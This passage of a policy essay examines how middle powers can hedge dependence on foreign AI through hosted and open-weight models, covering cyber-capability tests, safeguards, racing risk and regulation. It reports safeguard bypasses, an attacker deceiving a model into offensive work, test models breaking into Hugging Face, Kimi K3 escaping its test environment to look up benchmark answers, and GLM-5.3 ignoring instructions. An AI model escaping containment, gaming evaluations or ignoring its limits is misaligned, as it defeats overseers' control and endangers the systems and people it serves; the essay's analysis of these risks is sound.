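| Withdrawal after a fault | Developer, cloud company or their government | The company, for its own copy only |

The safety non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model Z.ai released in June, on cyberattack tasks and on biology tasks with possible harmful uses. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyberattack tests. Refusals that strict would stop many attackers, but they would also stop the Polish engineer unless Anthropic had vetted her company. Other closed models are easier to misuse. Far.ai, another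 non-profit, found hundreds of universal ways to bypass the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Monitoring can catch misuse that a model fails to refuse. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent against about 30 organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the group had deceived the model into treating the work as defensive testing, and the model did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. Anthropic could ban the accounts, but if the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, its victims would have had to notice the attack themselves. Developers can't always monitor hosted models, however. Anthropic cannot read the traffic of British government tools on Bedrock, so AWS and the ministries have to look for misuse.

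The electricity company can monitor a local model closely because it knows its staff and can log every request. It cannot monitor strangers who have downloaded the same model, but they have it whether or not the company installs it, so this hedge does little to help them. Hedging increases the danger mainly when governments pay for new open-weight models or persuade developers to publish weights they would otherwise have kept private.

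Updates also reach the two models differently. After the June order, Anthropic trained a new classifier and applied it to every Fable 5 customer. A local operator has to install each fix itself, including those for the program that runs the model, but no supplier can change or retire the operator's model. Britain's AI Security Institute lists this among the benefits of open weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, but warns that a developer that publishes weights permanently loses control over who uses them.

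Open weights make a model easier to inspect. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, on 30 October 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Anyone with enough computing power could have done the same, whereas Britain's institute needed Anthropic's cooperation to test Fable 5 before its release. But evaluators can't learn how a developer manages risk from the weights alone, and Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

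### Kimi K3 under test

UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the company's deadline for publishing the weights.

The first test, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and uses the 41 Chrome flaws mentioned earlier. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the test grades 16 capabilities, from reaching the vulnerable code to running code of the attacker's choice. Kimi K3 scored 32%, with all its points from the earlier stages, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

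The second test, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, involves about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The result therefore shows that Kimi K3 can complete such an attack, but only roughly how often. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one because it had no defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and contained a route that the designers had deliberately included.

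Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the network. The institutes had disabled the closed models' system-level safeguards, so the scores measure what the models can do, not how much each would help a member of the public.

The institutes' results do not show that open release caused Kimi K3's weak safeguards. The institutes published them before the weights were due, so they were probably testing a hosted copy. Moonshot could have put classifiers in front of that copy, as Anthropic does with its own models.

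### Newer and stronger open-weight models

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reported that the company first gave the model only to trusted partners, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. By late September, anyone could use it. Limited release can therefore give defenders a head start even when the developer plans to publish the weights, as long as the partners have enough time to fix the flaws they find.

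Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) note in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in September. These Anthropic researchers also tested the model's safeguards and found that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, but never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic designed the comparison and competes with Z.ai, GLM's developer, but the result fits SaferAI's finding about GLM-5.2.

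The Japanese evaluation found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code. In October the security research firm Irregular had the model attempt 13 multi-stage attacks. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions. A ministry that runs the model itself may have more to fear from this than from the model's hacking skill, because an agent that ignores its limits can damage the systems it is supposed to protect.

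Open-weight models still trail closed ones in cyber capabilities. Britain's institute put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for the models it tested through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The two estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the gap has widened again.

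### What Moonshot left out of training

Opponents of open release often argue that it means giving up safeguards altogether. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced in October 2026, is a useful test of that claim because the company tried to make the model less dangerous before anyone could download it.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at exploiting flaws as training continued. The company traced this to security material in some of the general training text and some of the practice tasks for reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model improves by trial and error. Moonshot removed the security material from both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

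It then compared two versions on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and has three attempts to run its own code.

| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another Chinese open-weight model | 85.7% |

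Moonshot's effort to cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new training would otherwise have raised the score by 57.2 points over Kimi K3, and the cut reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, about a sixth. An attacker who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore still gets a far better tool than Kimi K3. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports a slightly higher score for DeepSeek, so an attacker could get a slightly better tool there.

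*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) quotes Moonshot as wanting only to avoid weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot says closed models that had been public for at least three months were still ahead, so the release was defensible by that standard. However, a rule tied to the closed frontier lets open-weight models become more dangerous whenever closed ones do.

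How long such measures last depends on the stage at which the developer applies them. Britain's institute found that people with access to the weights can often easily reverse refusal training. Filtering material out before a model learns it is harder to undo. In 2025 researchers from the institute and EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on such text, much more than models with safeguards added later. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with the question.

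Moonshot's method probably gives weaker protection. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it started with whatever K3 had already learned. Hacking skills also overlap with ordinary programming far more than the skills for making biological weapons overlap with biology homework, so a developer cannot remove all the hacking skills without making the model worse at writing software.

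Operators can add their own safeguards. Mistral, for example, has published Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A hospital could put it between its staff and Kimi K3.1 Pro. That would help control use inside the hospital, but an attacker with another copy of Kimi would not install the classifier. Some safeguards therefore remain after open release, but none can constrain everyone who has the weights.

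China may soon limit what developers can publish. According to Baptista, a week before Moonshot's announcement China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools that find flaws. If the final rules cover model weights, foreign defenders could lose access to later versions, and attackers would still have the models they already had.

### When a cut-off removes the defences

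Withdrawing a model can itself make people less safe, as the security specialists who wrote to the US government in June argued. They also argued that the two Anthropic models were not unique, which weakens their safety argument, because a company that could use a similar model would have lost less. Teams that were in the middle of an investigation or had no replacement ready would have been harmed most.

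Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that AI may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. A company with hundreds of known flaws still to repair could lose little from 18 days without Fable 5. It would lose much more if it needed the model to write the repairs or work out how an intruder had got in.

Losing early access can do more damage than losing a service for a few weeks. Project Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software by the time comparable open-weight models arrived. Britain's institute treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, but defenders need access to the closed models to use that time. If the Polish company has to wait six weeks for a place and the lag is four months, it loses more than a third of its preparation time. If it never gets a place, it gains these abilities at the same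 time as its attackers.

That is the best argument for the July statement by Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others in favour of open models. Open-weight models are also cheaper. In the British institute's simulated attack, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A small water company might be able to afford regular checks at the lowest price. However, attackers save just as much. The companies behind the statement also gain from wider use of open models.

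The events of that month partly support both sides. OpenAI was running several models with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated test environment. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-weight models. Hugging Face used one such model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Papadatos is probably right about hospitals, but an organisation as skilled as Hugging Face can clearly use an open-weight model to protect itself.

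Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) treats what a model did that week as more important than the argument over whose models to use. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test, rather than a model that had "gone rogue". Their practical lesson for middle powers is that any organisation can practise containment on its own computers without owning a frontier model.

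To contain the model, the Polish engineer would give it a copy of the substation software on machines with no connection to the grid or the internet. She would give it no passwords that worked elsewhere and prevent it from altering the record of its actions. Telling a model to stay inside its environment is not enough, because Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. The engineer could also restrict what an agent based on Claude can reach, but that agent would need an open connection to the cloud company and would stop working if the service ended.

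### Faults that every customer shares

If every electricity company in Europe uses the same model to check its software, they may all miss the same flaw. Suppose any one model misses 5% of serious flaws. Two models that err independently would both miss only 0.25% of them (0.05 × 0.05), while the same model run twice might still miss nearly 5%.

Different models' errors are partly correlated, because developers train them on similar data. When researchers at Cornell compared more than 350 language models in 2025, they found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A second model is therefore a useful check, but less useful than multiplying the two models' error rates would suggest. A hidden fault in Claude or a bad update could also affect hospitals, banks and ministries on the same day.

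A provider that hosts a model can fix a fault for all its users at once. If a dozen governments each kept a copy of Kimi K3 as a fallback, they would also share its faults, but each would have to install every fix separately. Middle powers would be better protected if they kept models from different developers and compared the models' answers before an emergency.

### Which hedge is safer for which use

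A hosted model is usually safer for a service open to the public, such as GOV.UK Chat. Anyone can sign in and try to misuse the service, and if the British government ran the model itself, it would need to build the filters and monitoring that a good provider already has. A contract with a second supplier would cover most failures, and people could manage without the chatbot during the rest.

The case for running a model domestically is stronger for confidential paperwork. A hospital drafting discharge letters has a limited number of known users, and most of its risk comes from leaked records or mistakes that a doctor fails to notice. Running an open-weight model on the hospital's own computers keeps the records away from foreign companies. This is safer than a hosted service if the hospital logs each use, installs security updates and requires a doctor's approval before the model changes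 anything. A hospital without the staff to do this would be better off with a hosted service.

Cyber defence needs both guaranteed access to the best closed models and an isolated open-weight model as a hedge. Guaranteed access, including places in early-release programmes, gives defenders time before attackers get the same abilities. The open-weight model keeps some of the work going if that access fails. TechInformed cites guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on deciding who owns an AI agent, who approves its actions, who monitors it and who can stop it. A fallback without those arrangements could make an emergency worse, especially if its model ignores instructions, as GLM-5.3 did in Irregular's tests.

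A national company that offers an open-weight model to the public takes on the duties of the developer of a closed model. It has to filter requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, look for misuse, and suspend accounts. If it does, it can give a middle power much of the safety of a foreign service without the risk of a foreign cut-off. Without these safeguards, the service gives criminals a powerful tool that they can use without their own computers to run it.

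Governments that adapt a model have to test it again, because researchers have found since 2023 that further training on harmless examples can accidentally weaken refusals. A government that trains its own model holds every power in the first table, at least until it publishes the weights. Hosting the model instead of publishing the weights is safer while the model can do dangerous things that no public model can. But neighbouring countries would then depend on the new host, unless they obtained the kind of guarantee that Washington has so far refused to give.

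## How hedging affects racing, testing and common rules

A government that trains its own frontier model joins the competition to build the next one. Leicht writes in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that AI safety campaigners have largely hesitated to support European frontier models because they might add another competitor to the race. Cheaper hedges, such as negotiating for access or running Kimi K3 on a ministry's own computers, raise less concern because they don't involve racing to build a more powerful model.

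### Why more developers might mean less caution

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that developers willing to ignore safety may finish first. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects across 37 countries trying to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Several project leaders dismissed safety concerns.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

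A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't care who wins.

The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a small amount, δ, its chance of winning rises by δ/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so the cut brings an expected gain of δ*se*/μ. It also adds δ to the risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance when

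*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Safety falls as teams join because each one is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter.

The table applies the model's formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2.

| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows them all |
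|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this example, the race also becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own capabilities and those of their rivals. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and the leader has a reason to drop precautions when it sees a rival close behind.

Adding teams can lower the risk. When the maximum capability is 10, skill matters far more than cutting corners. If each team also knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

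Less enmity between teams also lowers the risk. With five teams that know nothing, halving the enmity in the table's example cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust and merging teams. By that reasoning, one developer shared by several middle powers would be safer than a separate one in each country, though it would still add a competitor.

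Later models support parts of this argument. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins. But in a long race, unsafe development becomes rare if others are likely enough to detect it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three companies and assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if they develop at full speed, a figure that is not an estimate of the real danger. Most of the difference between racing and coordinating disappears once the companies no longer compete for a prize. This result suggests that what a developer gains by winning matters as well as the number of developers.

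### A newcomer far behind the leaders

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends only on its lead over second place. Suppose the leader has a capability of 2, the runner-up has 1.6 and enmity is 1. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Adding a team with a capability of 1 doesn't change this, but adding one with a capability of 1.8 halves the lead and raises the chance of disaster to 80%.

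In the table, danger rises with the number of teams because the model gives each new team a random capability, and therefore a fair chance of being near the top. That assumption doesn't fit middle powers' developers, whose models lag far behind, as American developers know. Another national model like South Korea's A.X K1 would probably have little effect on how carefully Anthropic or OpenAI works. The shared frontier developer that Leicht has since proposed could have a larger effect, because its purpose would be to catch up.

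A competitor that is far behind may still take more risks itself. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired participants anonymously, with each representing a company. Over about ten rounds they chose between safe and unsafe development, and whoever had made the most progress at the end won. Falling behind pushed players towards unsafe development. Companies have more to lose than players in an experiment, so the effect may not be the same size for them.

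The 2013 model also leaves out some of the harm that trailing developers can do, because it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice, a developer six months behind can release an AI system that helps criminals attack hospitals, or publish methods that help a stronger rival. No middle power has come close enough to the frontier to show whether its presence makes the leaders less careful, so that part of the argument remains a prediction.

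### What buyers can demand

The main reply to the racing argument is that countries with alternative suppliers can insist on safer products. A developer will accept a testing requirement if meeting it costs less than the sales it would otherwise lose. If the buyer has no other supplier, the developer can refuse without losing sales, and the buyer may drop the requirement to keep its access.

Japan has written requirements of this kind into its government purchasing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) describes a 2026 guideline that gives officials check sheets for buying generative AI. Suppliers must pass a check before a system goes into use and another after a major update to the model. Japan also has an incident-reporting rule that covers its suppliers. The guideline binds only companies that sell to the government,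 and its existence does not show that any developer changed a model to comply. Japan set these terms while relying heavily on American models, so a buyer can at least ask for them without being independent.

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The service returned about four weeks later with an age check, clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to OpenAI training on their data. OpenAI did not have to make the underlying model safer. Italy had no equivalent model of its own, but it could easily wait because few Italian organisations relied on ChatGPT yet. A month without ChatGPT would disrupt Italy much more today.

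In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large technology companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later to protect its trade with the United States. A country that needed American AI models might likewise give up a safety rule to keep its access to them.

Leicht points out that the EU has several times postponed enforcing its AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI according to risk. American pressure may have contributed, but many European companies also wanted more time, so the delays are weak evidence that Europe feared losing access to frontier AI.

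Building models at home may give a country more power to demand safety, but it can also make its government less keen on safety rules. In November 2023, while the EU was finishing the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for general-purpose models. The French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha had both lobbied against strict rules. The final law still included binding rules for these models.

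### The rules in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and four colleagues examined the rules of middle powers, using a sample of the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including France, Japan, India, Britain, Kenya and Peru. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they searched official texts for provisions on assessing serious risks, testing models, banning dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

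They recorded whom each provision bound and whether it had legal force. They also recorded when a full search found nothing on a subject, and outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction. They found 101 laws, guidelines and strategies that met their criteria for covering general-purpose AI.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of the subjects, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. The researchers found 136 provisions on testing, six of them binding. Ninety provided for self-assessment by organisations, thirty allowed for an independent tester, and some offered both. Most specified a kind of test but not the result needed to pass.

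The working paper is inconsistent about South Korea. Its summary says that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but its detailed findings count an article of South Korea's 2025 AI law as such a requirement. Either way, very few middle powers require developers to test their models.

Rules for dealing with harm are also incomplete. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents, but only three set both a deadline and a penalty. No AI provider outside the EU had a binding duty to report such incidents. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 covered how people use AI and 24 covered what it can do. More than half of the prohibitions did not specify who would detect a violation.

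The study measures the content of the rules, not compliance with them. The team chose jurisdictions for regional spread and considered which languages it could read, rather than sampling at random, so the percentages may not hold for middle powers in general. It also excluded defence and drew its categories partly from EU law, which makes the EU look more complete.

Dependence on foreign models may be one reason for the weak rules, but the study does not test this. A Canadian expert told the researchers that Canada preferred sector-specific rules because its priority was helping companies sell AI. A government with several good suppliers might make the same choice.

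### Is regulation a waste of leverage?

Leicht thinks middle powers should stop trying to control how American and Chinese companies develop AI. He argues that an American developer can ask its own government for help whenever a European rule becomes a real burden. The EU spread its privacy rules abroad when few politicians were paying attention, and that is no longer possible with AI. He also thinks foreign regulation has hurt safety campaigners in the United States, where opponents accuse them of importing European ideas.

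He would rather governments prepare for AI misuse and secure a share of the economic benefits. Similarly, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

Leicht's doubts about Europe's influence have some support. Foreign companies often applied the EU's privacy rules everywhere because running two systems was expensive, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds the effect less apparent for AI than for online shops and social media. A developer can sell the same model everywhere and give the extra paperwork only to European customers. But a rule that requires changes to the model itself could affect everyone, because maintaining a separate European version would be expensive. Leicht accepts that the safety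 chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is an effective way to apply the law, but he doubts that the EU could enforce it against a developer that Washington supports.

The EU can influence other countries' AI rules even if they don't copy its law. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, describes how the EU's law could be one approach among several, with governments learning from each other. South Korea fits this description because it wrote its own law but, like the EU, uses a model's capabilities to decide which rules apply. Similar bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria had not passed by the end of July.

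Some useful rules also need little or no leverage over American developers. A government can order its hospitals and banks to report serious AI failures within three days without asking Anthropic or Washington for anything. It can also refuse to buy a new model until someone has tested it. A month's wait would usually do little harm outside cyber defence, so for most work a middle power's weak position matters less than Leicht implies.

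### Who may test a model before its release

Britain's AI Security Institute has had more influence on frontier models than most foreign governments, although it cannot force a developer to do anything. Companies let it test their models before release, and it reports weaknesses while they can still fix them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit this testing with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Britain has already gained this benefit from cooperation without needing a frontier developer of its own.

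On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that White House officials had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute and offered it only to American organisations. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

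The administration reversed the request 17 days after the first report. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 12 October 2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that American developers could again give Britain early access without going against the administration.

The episode shows that the US government can interrupt foreign testing just by asking. There is no public evidence that it demanded anything from Britain or that Britain made a concession to end the restriction. The British institute still has no right to see the next model, because the administration allowed developers to share but did not require it.

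The unpublished US review framework could limit access again. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the review can last up to 30 days, and that even the developer's employees would have limited access to the model during that time. The developer would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model 35 days after finishing it, and the American review takes the full 30 days. If British testers had to wait for that review to end, they would have five days before release. That would be enough to repeat some standard tests, but possibly not to find an unusual fault and get it fixed. If the two governments tested at the same time, Britain could have the full 35 days.

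British testing also matters because the American results may stay secret. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) cites a report that the administration in June told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its model assessments. The centre still published with Britain its findings on China's Kimi K3 in July, so any ban was incomplete.

The EU has the legal powers that Britain lacks. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, and the EU's AI Office can impose fines. However, the act covers models that companies put on the European market, so it might not give the office early access to a model that only American organisations can use. Britain could pass a similar law, but a developer might then release its models there later. As with purchasing, good alternatives would make that delay easier to accept.

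Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the British institute to depend less on early access. Other governments already use Inspect, its free software for running tests, and the institute could also help domestic companies learn to test models for power stations or hospitals. They think Britain could act as an honest broker on technical questions, such as how to verify what a developer has done, because it is not one of the two AI superpowers.

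### Pressing for limits together

Some campaigners want middle powers to go further and make the United States and China limit dangerous AI development. Leicht describes a plan by two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, under which middle powers would jointly threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. He says the organisations are honest about how much force this would take, but he considers the plan politically impossible because it offers no way to back down and each member could gain by leaving. Carrying out the threat would also be extremely dangerous.

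The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a milder proposal from September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which AI capabilities and uses to ban and how to check compliance. Leicht doubts that any American government would let other countries decide what it may develop. There is also little national law to build on. Schwab and colleagues matched prohibitions to the campaign's subjects and found one on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks. No prohibition in their data defined the level of capability at which it would apply.

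Interest in limits has grown since Leicht wrote in January. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on governments to "pace the frontier". In October, Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relayed reports that Britain was preparing to call for international regulation. These are only calls for action, but a treaty that a leading developer wants would be easier to negotiate than one middle powers tried to impose.

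People who want such a treaty have a reason to prefer few developers. An agreement between the United States and China would involve only one relationship. If a group of middle powers also built a frontier model, there would be three, and each side would have to check that the other two were not cheating. But having few developers has not been enough to produce an agreement so far. In August 2026, the only binding international treaty on AI came from the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, and did not address loss of control or help with making weapons of mass destruction.

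Nuclear testing offers some historical evidence that a few powerful states can achieve something through common rules even when others refuse to join. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. France refused to sign. It had built its own bomb partly because it doubted that the United States would always protect it, and it still needed tests to catch up. China also refused, and tested its first bomb the following year. France continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and China until 1980, while the United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground for decades. Still, the treaty greatly reduced atmospheric testing and the fallout from it.

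An AI developer shared by middle powers might resist limits for the same reason France did, especially if the limits took effect while it was still behind the leading developers. Its members could reduce that risk by promising, before they started building, to accept any limits that the United States and China both adopted. They would then have their own model and a place in the negotiations, but the model might never reach the frontier, which was the justification for its cost.
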